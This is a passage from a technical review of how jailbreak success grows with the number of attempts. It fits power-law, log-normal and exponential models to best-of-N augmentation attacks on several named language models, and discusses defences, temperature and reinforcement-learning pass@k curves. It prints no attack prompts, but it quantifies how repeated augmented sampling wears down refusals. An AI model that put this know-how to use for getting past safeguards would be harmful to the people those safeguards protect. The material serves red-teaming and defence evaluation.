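Only these three of the twelve combinations reached 95% between 200 and 1,000 attempts. Three others had passed it earlier, and six were still below it at 1,000. The longest of the three extrapolations extends to only 2.4 times the number of attempts in the data, and the last forecast is below the 200 attempts already made. The test therefore gives little idea of the error when extrapolating to tens or hundreds of times as many attempts.

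Microsoft's *SABER*, a software package that implements the methods of Feng's group, makes both kinds of forecast from the number of successes and attempts for each prompt. The example in its instructions has ten prompts with 100 attempts each. That is enough to demonstrate the commands, but with a sample of that size from a distribution like Beta(0.4, 4), the standard error of b would be around 0.2, half of b's value of 0.4.

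## Checking whether the curve really is a power law

Every forecasting method above except plugging in observed rates assumes the curve is a power law in N. Real curves can fall faster than any power law if very hard prompts are too rare or absent, or level off if some prompts never succeed. These shapes can look much the same at a hundred attempts, but the number of prompts still without a success at ten thousand differs greatly between them.

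### The local exponent

The simplest check is the local exponent, which is the tail exponent measured over one stretch of the curve. Between two budgets N₁ and N₂ it is

local exponent = log(F(N₁)/F(N₂)) / log(N₂/N₁)

If 40% of the prompts have no success after 100 attempts and 20% have none after 1,000, the local exponent is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. For an exact power law, the local exponent is the same between any two numbers of attempts. The table shows the local exponent over four tenfold increases in N for four distributions of p.

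| Distribution of p | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | F(10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.4, 4) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 4.2% |
| Log-normal with a median of 1.2% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 0.4% |
| Beta(0.4, 4), shifted so that no p is below 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 4.31 | 0.0002% |
| Beta(0.4, 4), but 10% of prompts never succeed | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 13.8% |

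Only the first distribution has a power-law tail, but the exponent rises over the first two steps for all four, so a rise at small N isn't evidence against a power law. The distributions differ at larger N, where the exponent settles, keeps climbing, rises sharply or falls back, depending on the distribution.

By then few prompts remain, so any estimate of the exponent is noisy. Of 159 prompts drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), about 17 would have no success after 1,000 attempts each, and about 7 would have none after 10,000. An exponent calculated from those two counts has a standard error of about 0.13. With this many prompts, a tester could distinguish an exponent of 0.4 from one of 1.2, but not from one of 0.5.

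Plotting −log(success rate) instead can show the difference sooner. On that scale, the curve for Beta(0.4, 4) is almost straight from the start, while the log-normal's exponent rises from 0.32 to 1.24. This works only because success is fairly common in the example, since a beta distribution with much lower success rates gives a rising exponent on both scales.

### When no prompt is hard enough

The steepest curve in the table comes from a set in which every prompt has at least a small chance of success. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive the formula for this case:

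F(N) ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

The derivation adds one step to the power-law theorem. If p_min is the lowest per-prompt success rate, each prompt's chance of failure can be written as 1 − p = (1 − p_min)·(1 − ε), where ε measures how much easier the prompt is than the hardest possible one. Then (1 − p)^N = (1 − p_min)^N·(1 − ε)^N. The first factor is the same for every prompt, so it comes out of the average as an exponential with μ = −log(1 − p_min) (about p_min when p_min is small). If the share of prompts with ε below x is proportional to x^ν for small x, the second factor averages to a power law with exponent ν. When p_min = 0, the exponential disappears, leaving the ordinary power law.

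Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived the ν = 1 case of this formula. For their reciprocal distribution with lower limit α, F(N) is proportional to (1 − α)^N/N.

The local exponent at a given N is ν + μN, so it grows linearly with N. With ν = 0.4 and p_min = 0.001, which makes μ about 0.001, the exponent is 0.5 at N = 100, 1.4 at N = 1,000 and 10.4 at N = 10,000. The exponential starts to dominate at about N = ν/μ, here 400. A tester who stops well before that point will see what looks like an ordinary power law.

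Halder and colleagues compared unmodified requests with requests containing text an attacker had added to weaken the refusal. When the added text was absent or had only a weak effect, the curves followed a power law. When it had a strong effect, the failure curve bent downward, as the formula predicts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports the same general pattern across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two ways of finding the added text and two public collections of harmful requests. Some stronger models were exceptions. The curve for a commercial GPT model stayed approximately straight even under attack, whereas the one for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent sharply.

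They also offer a theory of how a lower limit on p might arise. In a simplified system that writes with only two symbols, the possible answers fall into safe and unsafe clusters, and the added text shifts probability towards the unsafe ones. If the shift is weak, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe and p can still be arbitrarily close to zero, whereas a strong shift gives every prompt a minimum chance of an unsafe answer. One mechanism can therefore produce both regimes, but a real model could have the same curves for other reasons.

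A good fit to the formula is also weak evidence, because the extra constant μ lets it match almost any downward bend. The log-normal distribution in the table has no lower limit on p, yet the formula with ν = 0.45 and μ = 0.0005 reproduces its local exponents of about 0.50 at N = 100 and 0.96 at N = 1,000. The two differ at N = 10,000, where the formula gives a local exponent of about 5.5 and leaves 0.03% of prompts without a success, while the log-normal gives about 1.5 and leaves 0.4%. Plotting the local exponent against N and against log N can therefore distinguish them. An exponential factor gives a straight line in the first plot, and a log-normal gives a nearly straight line in the second.

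### An exponent that keeps drifting

In a log-normal distribution, there are prompts at every scale of p down to zero, but their number falls off faster than any power of p. Biroli argues that jailbreaking data have this form. The model comes from the physics of glasses, in which a particle has to cross an energy barrier to move between stable states. Each request has a barrier of its own, each augmentation adds a random amount to it, and the chance of a harmful answer falls exponentially with the total height. Five constants describe how the barriers vary. With one answer per augmentation, the curve depends almost entirely on two of them, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of −log p across requests, which approximately follows a normal distribution. (This μ is unrelated to the μ of Halder and colleagues.)

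For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Biroli estimated μ = 4.40 and σ = 1.76, the values used in the table's log-normal row. The median p is e^(−4.40), or 1.2%, and a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides p by 5.8. About 45% of requests have p below 0.01, 7.7% below 0.001 and 0.31% below 0.0001. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore cuts the share of requests about sixfold, and lowering it to 0.0001 cuts the share another 25-fold. With Beta(0.4, 4), each tenfold drop cuts the share about 2.5-fold, so the exponent stays constant.

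Biroli derives an approximate formula for the local exponent:

local exponent ≈ W/σ² + W/(2(1 + W)²)

Here W satisfies W·e^W = σ²·N·e^(−μ). At N = 100, the right-hand side is 3.80, so W is 1.17 and the local exponent is 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. At N = 10,000, the right-hand side is a hundred times larger, so W is 4.45 and the exponent is 1.44 + 0.07 = 1.51. The exponent keeps rising with N, and at very large N each further tenfold increase in N adds about log(10)/σ² to it, or 0.74 with these constants.

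Suppose a tester measures the slope of 0.5 at N = 100 and assumes it stays fixed. The tester would then forecast that nearly 4% of requests will have no success at N = 10,000, about nine times the 0.4% forecast from the log-normal. For 400 requests, the fixed slope gives 15 with no success and the log-normal gives 2. When Biroli ran 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on this model, 4 had no success.

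The measured local exponents also lie between a fixed exponent and those of the log-normal. Biroli's two automatic judges are Granite Guardian and the stricter HarmBench classifier.

| N | Measured, Granite | Log-normal with the constants above | Measured, HarmBench | Biroli's model fitted to HarmBench verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
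| 300 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The model matches the stricter judge's exponents closely. With the lenient judge, the exponent rises more slowly than the log-normal implies.

A beta distribution also makes the exponent rise at first, so the better evidence against it is that the rise doesn't slow down. A beta distribution that matches the first and last Granite values would give an exponent of about 0.77 at N = 300 and then level off near 0.9. The measured exponent was 0.63 at N = 300 and was still rising steadily at N = 3,000.

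### Testing the log-normal at 10,000 attempts

To test extrapolation directly, Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 augmentations of each of 400 harmful requests, forecast F(N) up to N = 10,000 and compared the forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 augmentations per request. Biroli tested the beta fit of Feng and colleagues and a plain power law in the same way. The table gives the average error in log₁₀ F(N) for N between 100 and 10,000. An error of 0.09 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of 1.2, 0.29 by a factor of about 2, and 1.30 by a factor of 20.

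| Model and judge | Biroli's model | Beta fit | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Biroli's model had the smallest error in every row. It also did better on requests left out of the fit. When Biroli fitted it to a random half of the requests and forecast the other half, its errors under the two stricter standards were 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the beta fit.

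The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 augmentations, or 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the run being forecast. That is enough to measure p for all but the hardest requests. The test is therefore better evidence of which distribution describes the requests than of how well a tester could forecast from few answers. With only one answer to each augmentation, a tester would know far less about the hardest requests and would have to choose between a beta and a log-normal distribution mainly by assumption.

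How the fit handled requests with few successes mattered as much as which distribution it assumed. An earlier version of Biroli's fit dropped every request with fewer than three successes. When a success required both judges to agree, its errors were 0.17 for the smaller model and 0.22 for the larger one, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the beta fit. The later version assumed the same distribution as the earlier one but kept the requests without a success.

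Biroli tested the fits at N = 10,000 on only two models, both from the Qwen family, and checked the general form on three more with up to 9 billion parameters. Most runs added random noise to the numerical representation of the input text, which requires access to the model's internals. A smaller run altered the characters of the request instead, as Hughes and colleagues did. The same kind of distribution fitted those results up to N = 100, but Biroli didn't extend that run to 10,000. We don't yet know whether the exponent also drifts upward in large commercial models when only the text is altered.

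A second collection, of 200 requests, gave mixed evidence. Biroli fitted the laws to 50 augmentations of each request and tested them on 1,950 others. With Granite's verdicts, the error was 0.11 for Biroli's model, 0.19 for the beta fit and 0.78 for a power law. With the stricter standards, all three were within 0.04, but F(N) was still 43% or 68% at the end of the run, depending on the standard, because 86 or 135 of the 200 requests had no success. With so many requests remaining, the close agreement is weak evidence about which law would hold over more attempts.

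In Biroli's statistical tests, the fitted barriers were also compatible with a normal distribution for every model and both judges. This is weaker support than the extrapolation, because such tests are mostly sensitive to the middle of a distribution. F(10,000) depends on requests nearly three standard deviations from the mean, and a set of 400 contains only one or two of those.

### When one prompt takes over

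In any finite set of m prompts, the hardest one eventually dominates F(N). If its success probability, p_min, is above zero, the curve ends up close to (1/m)(1 − p_min)^N, which is the formula of Halder and colleagues with ν = 0 and C = 1/m. The hardest prompt begins to dominate at around N = 1/p_min, and the local exponent then grows in proportion to N.

Biroli thinks the exponential curves reported by Halder and colleagues are an effect of this kind rather than a different law. In Biroli's own data for the 3B model, with Granite as the judge, the local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. The hardest of the 400 requests had 90 flagged answers in 10,000 attempts, a rate of 0.9%, so the takeover came at about N = 111. When the HarmBench classifier judged the same answers, Biroli's fit gives a takeover at about N = 20,000.

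Since the answers were identical, the early takeover must come from Granite's false positives on the hardest requests, which set a lower limit on p. A tester who sees a sudden downward bend should judge the last few successes again before interpreting the bend.

Testing more prompts can help distinguish the two explanations. If an attack gives every possible prompt a minimum p, the bend stays at the same N as the set grows. If the bend comes from the hardest prompt in a limited sample, it moves to larger N, because a larger sample usually contains a harder prompt. In Biroli's random subsets, the bend moved to larger N as the subsets grew. But those runs used a different kind of attack from the one Halder and colleagues studied, so they don't establish what caused the earlier curves to bend. Halder's finding that the bend appears only under strong attacks fits both explanations, since a strong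 attack also raises the p of the hardest prompt in a limited set and brings the bend within the measured range.

How far the bend should move depends on the tail. For Beta(0.4, 4), doubling the number of prompts multiplies the takeover point by 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7. For the log-normal with μ = 4.40 and σ = 1.76, doubling from 400 to 800 prompts moves it only from about 11,000 attempts to about 17,000. Because a small shift is easy to miss, the comparison needs subsets of very different sizes, such as 50 and 800 prompts.

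A tester can check a fitted distribution by comparing its expected takeover point with the observed one. Among 159 prompts drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), the hardest would typically have a p of about 0.6 in a million, so it would take over only after more than a million attempts. If the curve for a real set of 159 prompts turned exponential after a few thousand attempts, a beta distribution with α = 0.4 would probably be wrong. A tester can also calculate what share of the estimated F(N) comes from the hardest prompt and disregard the local exponent once that share is large. For the 7B model with Granite's verdicts, no request accounted for more than half of F(N) up to N = 5,000, so the drift up to N = 3,000 in the table above is not due to a single request.

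The same considerations apply to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute its steep curve to the lack of a tail of hard requests, since all 159 requests succeeded within the budget. That explains the measured curve, which reaches zero once the last request succeeds and so drops steeply on a logarithmic axis. But a larger set of requests might still have a power-law tail.

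If p were uniform between 0 and 1, for example, its tail exponent b would be 1 and F(N) would be exactly 1/(N + 1). After 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 requests, the expected number without a success would be 159/10,001, or about 0.016, so every request would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The hardest request would typically have a p of about 0.006, so the curve would turn exponential within a few hundred attempts. Llama's results are therefore compatible with a true lower limit on p, with a log-normal distribution, and with a steep power law cut short because the set has only 159 requests. Only more requests could distinguish these possibilities, because further attempts at requests that have already succeeded add nothing at large N.

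### Ceilings

Prompts that can never succeed (p = 0) have the opposite effect. If they make up a share π of the prompts, F(N) levels off at π and the local exponent falls towards zero. Levi's fits include a ceiling factor that allows for this.

Over a limited range, a ceiling looks like a smaller tail exponent. In the table at the start of this section, the distribution with 10% impossible prompts has a local exponent of 0.15 between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. A tester with only those two measurements would report a power law with b = 0.15 and forecast that F(N) will fall from 13.8% at N = 10,000 to 9.8% at N = 100,000. The actual value at N = 100,000 is 11.5%, and F(N) can never fall below 10%.

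A ceiling can also hide another departure from a power law. If 2% of prompts never succeed and the rest follow the log-normal with μ = 4.40 and σ = 1.76, the local exponent is 0.62 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and 0.57 between 1,000 and 10,000. This looks like a power law with b ≈ 0.6 over two powers of ten, although neither group of prompts follows one, because the ceiling happens to cancel the upward drift in the log-normal's local exponent. Three impossible prompts in a set of 159 are enough to do this.

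More attempts can eventually reveal a ceiling, but inspecting the prompts that never succeeded takes less compute. Those prompts may have failed because of a wrong reference answer, a broken test or a false alarm that ended the attempts early. If such errors explain every failure, it makes sense to repair or remove those prompts and plot the curve again.

### Attempts that depend on one another

So far, every shape has come from differences between prompts. Levi's rival model has none. Every prompt has the same probability q of failing a single attempt, but later attempts add less and less because they resemble earlier ones. N attempts are then worth only

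effective attempts = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + N^(−κ)

and F(N) is q raised to that number. The constant κ sets how quickly attempts become redundant.

With κ = 0, the attempts are independent and F(N) falls exponentially. With κ = 1, the sum grows like log N, and since q^(log N) equals N^(−log(1/q)), the curve is a power law with b = log(1/q). A failure probability of q = 0.67 gives b = 0.4. With κ between 0 and 1, the curve falls faster than a power law but slower than an exponential. With κ above 1, the sum approaches a finite limit and F(N) levels off. Correlated attempts can therefore produce what looks like a hard tail, a drifting exponent or a ceiling. Levi found that, for large N, this model fits the curves of Brown and colleagues about as well as the beta model does.

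Levi also looked for such correlations in a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses and rebuilds images. It was trained on 400 pictures of clothing, and an attempt succeeded if the rebuilt picture was close enough to the original. Errors were correlated across attempts, and an effective number of attempts calculated from these correlations approximately reproduced the success curves.

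Levi measured the correlation by multiplying the errors of two attempts at the same picture and averaging over all the pictures. If some pictures are harder than others, both attempts at a hard picture tend to have large errors, and the average shows a correlation even when the attempts at each picture are independent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the correlation comes from dependence between attempts or from unequal difficulty.

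One way to separate the two explanations is to make a second set of attempts at the same prompts in a fresh session. If prompts differ in difficulty, those that rarely succeeded the first time will rarely succeed again. If all prompts are equally hard and the attempts within a session merely resemble one another, the prompts that did badly the first time should do no worse than the others the second time. In Bay and Yearick's repeated sessions, p hardly drifted, and Biroli's two separate measurements of the same requests agreed closely. Both results point to differences between prompts.

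The other is the order of successes within a long record. For example, a tester can divide a record of 10,000 attempts at one prompt, 100 of them successful, into 100 consecutive blocks of 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, about 63 blocks will contain at least one success. If the successes come in runs of ten, only about ten blocks will. The total is the same in both cases, so a tester who stores only totals can't run this check. Neither can one who stops at the first success. Storing every verdict in order allows the check and takes almost no extra space.

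### Success against computing power

Some published curves have something other than the number of attempts on the horizontal axis. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four types of attack by the number of arithmetic operations each used. They fitted a saturating exponential, which approaches a ceiling and closes the same fraction of the remaining gap with each additional unit of computation.

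This doesn't contradict a power law in N, because several of these attacks use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. Their chance of success therefore changes from one attempt to the next, and the math for repeated attempts with a fixed p no longer applies. Attacks also differ in how much compute each attempt takes, so a curve can have a different shape when plotted against compute than when plotted against N.

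The comparison is closer for attacks that just sample many times, using the same amount of compute for each sample. Compute is then proportional to N, so a saturating exponential implies that every prompt that can succeed has about the same p. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran found that success depends strongly on the type of harm requested, which is hard to reconcile with this. The formula may still fit well enough over a short range. If p follows Beta(0.4, 4), a saturating exponential through the success rates at N = 10 and N = 100 gives 67% at N = 30, where the true rate is 59%. It never rises above 74%, although the true rate reaches 89% by N = 1,000. One extra measurement between N = 10 and N = 100 would expose the wrong shape if the test included enough prompts to detect a difference of eight points.

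## What makes the curve steeper or flatter

A new attack, a defence or further training can shift a success curve, which multiplies the number of attempts needed for each success rate by the same factor. It can also change the tail exponent b, which makes that factor grow or shrink with the number of attempts, N. A factor measured at ten attempts therefore still applies at ten thousand only if the curve shifts and b stays the same.

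### Shifts and changes of exponent

The curve shifts when every small per-attempt success probability p is multiplied by the same factor s. A prompt's chance of failing all N attempts is then about e^(−spN), which was previously its chance of failing all sN attempts.

The exponent changes when p changes by a different factor on hard prompts than on easy ones. Suppose a defence raises every p to the power 4/3. A p of 0.1 falls to about half its value, while a p of 0.0001 falls to about a twentieth. The share of prompts with p below a small x was proportional to x^b and is now proportional to x^(3b/4), so an exponent of 0.4 becomes 0.3.

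The table compares the two kinds of change for a curve that follows F(N) = N^(−0.4) from N = 10 onwards. One defence shifts the curve by a factor of four. The other lowers the exponent to 0.3 and, at N = 10, has the same effect as the first.

| N | F(N), no defence | F(N), shift | F(N), lower exponent | Factor by which the lower exponent multiplies the attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.8% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 4 |
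| 100 | 15.8% | 27.6% | 34.7% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 11.0% | 17.4% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 4.4% | 8.7% | 22 |

With ten attempts per prompt, a tester can see that both defences work. A tester who knows that a defence is a shift can also estimate the factor of four, which then holds at every N, but ten attempts aren't enough to tell which kind of change a defence makes. Even at N = 100, the success rates under the two defences differ by only 7 percentage points, and with 159 prompts each rate has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Estimating b from the counts doesn't help much. In the earlier example, with 100 attempts at each of 159 prompts, the estimate of b had a standard error of about 0.05. The difference between two independent estimates would therefore have a standard error of about 0.07, while the true difference here is 0.1.

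Comparing slopes over the same range of N can also mislead. Dividing every p in the Beta(0.4, 4) example by 100 leaves b at 0.4, but it lowers the slope of −log(success rate) between 1 and 100 attempts from 0.45 to 0.22, because success is now rare and the curve has not reached its power-law range. It is safer to compare slopes where the two curves have similar success rates.

### Augmentation

Hughes and colleagues tested how much augmentation contributes by also sending each unaltered request 500 times. With augmentation, the success rate at N = 500 was 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o. Without it, the rates were about 7%, 2.5% and 19%. (The paper's text gives the 56% to GPT-4o and the 68% to Claude. The rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply about 57% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o, so the text probably swaps them.)

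The curves were also much steeper with augmentation, but the curves without it ended at low success rates, where even a pure shift would make them look flatter. The test therefore shows that augmentation has a large effect, but not that it changes the tail exponent. It might well change the exponent, since a request that always fails in its original wording may succeed in an altered form, and augmentation would then raise the smallest values of p the most.

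An augmented prompt that has worked once works again only about 20% of the time overall, and 30% for text. Even these low repeat rates can be far above p, the chance that a randomly augmented version of the request succeeds. If 1% of a request's augmentations succeed 30% of the time and the rest never do, p is only 0.3%, but the repeat rate is 30%. The repeat rate therefore reflects how much a request's augmentations differ in how often they succeed, which doesn't affect the success curve when each augmentation gets only one answer.

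### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At 1 the model samples from the probabilities it has computed, and at 0 it always picks the most probable word, apart from small numerical variations. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their text attacks at temperature 0, the final success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points, for Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without augmentation, the success rate at temperature 0 hardly grew over 500 attempts. Augmentation can evidently supply most of the variation needed for repeated attempts to raise the success rate.

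Biroli predicts the effect of temperature from the barrier model. The probability that an altered request gets a harmful answer is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

where T is the temperature, α is the request's own barrier and η is the barrier that the augmentation adds. Only η depends on temperature. With α = 1.81, the average for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an altered request that succeeds 1% of the time at T = 1 should succeed 0.06% of the time at T = 0.5 and 2.5% at T = 1.5. If temperature acted on both barriers, the predictions would be 0.01% and 4.6%. Biroli fitted the model at T = 1 and tested it on 100 requests at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. Its errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of the version in which temperature acts on both barriers.

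The effect on a request's average p is milder, because most successes come from augmentations with a small η, which temperature hardly affects. Averaging over η, which follows an exponential distribution with rate β, gives

p = e^(−α)·βT/(1 + βT)

For a typical request to this model, β is about 0.41, so halving the temperature from 1 multiplies p by 0.58. For requests with β one standard deviation above or below that, the factor is 0.62 or 0.56, respectively. This halving therefore shifts the model's curve with little change in its shape, and reaching the same success rate takes about 1.7 times as many attempts.

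The formula can't hold down to temperature 0, where it implies that no attempt ever succeeds. Hughes and colleagues had many successes at that temperature, though they used other models and a different kind of augmentation.

### Attack methods that change places

If two attacks differ only by a shift, the same one is ahead at every N. The two attacks that Feng and colleagues tested against GPT-4.1-mini must differ by more than a shift, because random text changes overtake a trained attack model by N = 15.

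The success rates of the trained attack model and random changes at 200 and 1,000 attempts confirm that their exponents differ, without any assumption about the distribution of p. With one judge, the share of requests without a success fell from 33.1% to 24.8% for the trained attack model and from 16.7% to 7.4% for random changes, which gives local exponents of 0.18 and 0.51. With the other judge, the exponents are 0.19 and 0.45, so the difference doesn't depend on a single judge's errors. If its exponent stayed at 0.18, the trained attack model would need roughly 800 times as many attempts to get from 24.8% to 7.4%.

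The trained attack model may write similar prompts, so that if one fails on a request, most of the others fail too. Feng and colleagues did not test this. The ranking also depends on the target model. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trained attack model was ahead at N = 1,000 with both judges.

Hughes and colleagues also combined augmentation with other jailbreaking methods, and reported how many times fewer attempts the combination needed to reach one particular success rate. That ratio holds for the whole curve only if the combination shifts the curve without changing its slope.

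### Training in a solvable model

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, uses a model simple enough to solve to work out how training could change the exponent. The model learns a linear formula from D training examples and uses it to predict a number from a fixed set of features. (Levi writes N for the number of training examples and k for the number of attempts.) Each example has a correct average answer, but individual answers scatter around it with variance σ²/τ. The precision τ differs between examples, and a low τ makes an example hard. Each attempt draws a new answer and succeeds if that answer lies within a fixed distance of the prediction.

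Suppose first that training has been perfect, so that every prediction equals the correct average. For small τ, p is then proportional to √τ, because a wider normal distribution is lower at its centre. Levi assumes a gamma distribution for τ, in which the share of examples with τ below a small t is proportional to t^(β/2). The share with p below x is therefore proportional to x^β, and the tail exponent is b = β. More training can't change it. (This β is not the one in Biroli's model.)

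With limited training, the prediction misses the average by some error B, and

p ≈ c·√τ·e^(−B²τ/(2σ²))

with a constant c. A large error makes p tiny even for an example that is not inherently hard. Under some regularity conditions, Levi derives a failure curve with two terms:

F(N) ≈ P₁·N^(−β) + P₂·N^(−γ)

Here γ is inversely proportional to the model's average squared error. The term with the smaller exponent dominates at large N. While γ is below β, training steepens the curve by removing examples that are hard only because the model predicts them badly. Once γ exceeds β, the exponent stays at β and further training can only reduce the constants, which shifts the curve without making it steeper. Levi concludes that a developer should train the model until the exponent stops rising, and then use more attempts.

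Levi tested this on image labels that people disagree on and on school-level mathematics problems. For the second test, a small language model was trained on between 10 and 6,309 solutions written by a larger one. In both tests the exponent rose with training and then levelled off. But Levi measured the exponent over a fixed range of attempts, where a shift alone can steepen the curve, so part of the rise may not reflect a change in the tail.

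Levi's model also assumes that β is above 2, but the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for language models are all below 0.5. Levi argues that the results for repeated attempts extend to lower values of β if the predictions still converge on the correct averages. When β is 1 or less, however, the scatter is so extreme that it has no finite mean, and Levi's least-squares fit doesn't converge. Levi's conjecture that more pretraining steepens the curves of large language models therefore needs separate evidence. The parallel curves that Brown and colleagues found within model families look more like shifts than steepening.

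### Reinforcement learning and crossing curves

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, which makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

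If the trained model's curve crosses below the starting model's, training must have lowered p for some problems. If p had risen or stayed the same for every problem, the chance of failing all N attempts, (1 − p)^N, would not have risen for any of them, and the trained model's success rate would be at least as high at every N. For example, if p is 0.2 for half the problems and 0.01 for the rest, and training changes these values to 0.8 and 0.001, the success rate at N = 1 rises from 10.5% to 40%. But the starting model is ahead from N = 11, and at N = 100 its success rate is 82%, compared with 55% for the trained model.

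Yue and colleagues measured a similar change in the distributions. After training, more problems had success rates near 1, fewer had low but positive rates, and more had a measured rate of zero. They call the last group unsolvable, but a measured zero may only mean that p is too small to produce a success in the number of attempts made. In the example, the trained model would solve practically every problem with 10,000 attempts. A crossing therefore doesn't prove that the trained model has a lower ceiling or even a smaller tail exponent.

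Lucky guesses probably do not explain the starting models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a starting model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The loss of variety in the trained models' answers does not fully explain the lead either. Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's improved its success rate at large N only slightly.

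*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models problem by problem, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts in its main comparisons. One trained model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 problems that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem with p near 1/n may be solved in one test and not in the next, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

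The effect differed between tasks:

| Task | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs | 12% at N = 1, 100% at 2,048 | 96% at N = 1, 100% at 2,048 |
| Counting legs | 4% at N = 1, 40% at 1,024 | 28% at N = 1, 30% at 1,024 |

In the graph task, training made solutions much easier to find, and the model could still solve every problem it could solve before. In the counting task, the trained model gained only two points from 1,023 further attempts, so it must have solved most problems either easily or almost never. On three other tasks, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

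Standard reinforcement learning has difficulty with the hard tail because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem the model never solves during training provides no reward to learn from. The paper argues that a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, can overcome this. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites evidence that longer training and extra rewards for unlikely correct answers can also increase the number of problems solved at large N. Training on a stronger model's solutions avoids the difficulty, and Yue and colleagues found that it raised the whole curve.

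The length limit on answers complicates these comparisons, because an attempt that runs out of space counts as a failure. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length. Under tight limits, 82% of the change in single-attempt success came from changes in how often the models finished their answers. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points. Yang made eight attempts per problem, which is too few to show much about the hardest problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still treats whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities as an open question.

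### Instruction tuning and the spread of difficulty

Biroli compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, under attacks of the same strength. The training raised the mean of −log p from 0.72 to 4.40, and the median p fell from 49% to 1.2%, roughly 40-fold. The standard deviation of −log p rose from 0.32 to 1.76, so requests differed far more in difficulty. With these values, ten attempts would succeed on about 99% of requests before the training and 24% after it. Both figures depend on the lenient judge, Granite Guardian, and on a single pair of models.

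The spread depends on the attack as well as the model. When Biroli increased the noise added to requests to the smaller 3B model, the mean of −log p fell from 6.77 to 3.18 and the standard deviation fell from 1.60 to 0.55. The stronger attack therefore shifted the curve and made it steeper.

Biroli argues that a wide spread of difficulty protects a model at large N but weakens it at small N. One can check this by comparing two log-normal distributions with the same median p of 1.2% but standard deviations of 0.55 and 1.76.

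| N | Success rate, narrow spread | Success rate, wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 13% | 24% |
| 100 | 70% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 93% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99.6% |

The claim holds only because the comparison fixes the median. The wide distribution does worse at small N because its mean p is 5.1% instead of 1.4%. If the mean stays fixed, spreading p out lowers the success rate at every N above 1, because the requests that become harder raise F(N) more than those that become easier lower it.

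A model can have a lower success rate at large N and still protect most requests poorly. Suppose that one model has p = 0.01 for each of 100 harmful requests, while another has p = 0.000001 for ten of them and 0.02 for the other ninety. After 1,000 attempts per request, the success rate is practically 100% for the first model and 90% for the second. But each attempt at those ninety requests is twice as likely to succeed on the second model, and its success rate after ten attempts is 16.5%, compared with 9.6% for the first. The second model may still be preferable if the ten protected requests are by far the most dangerous, but F(N) doesn't reflect this because it counts every request equally.

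## How far a forecast can be trusted

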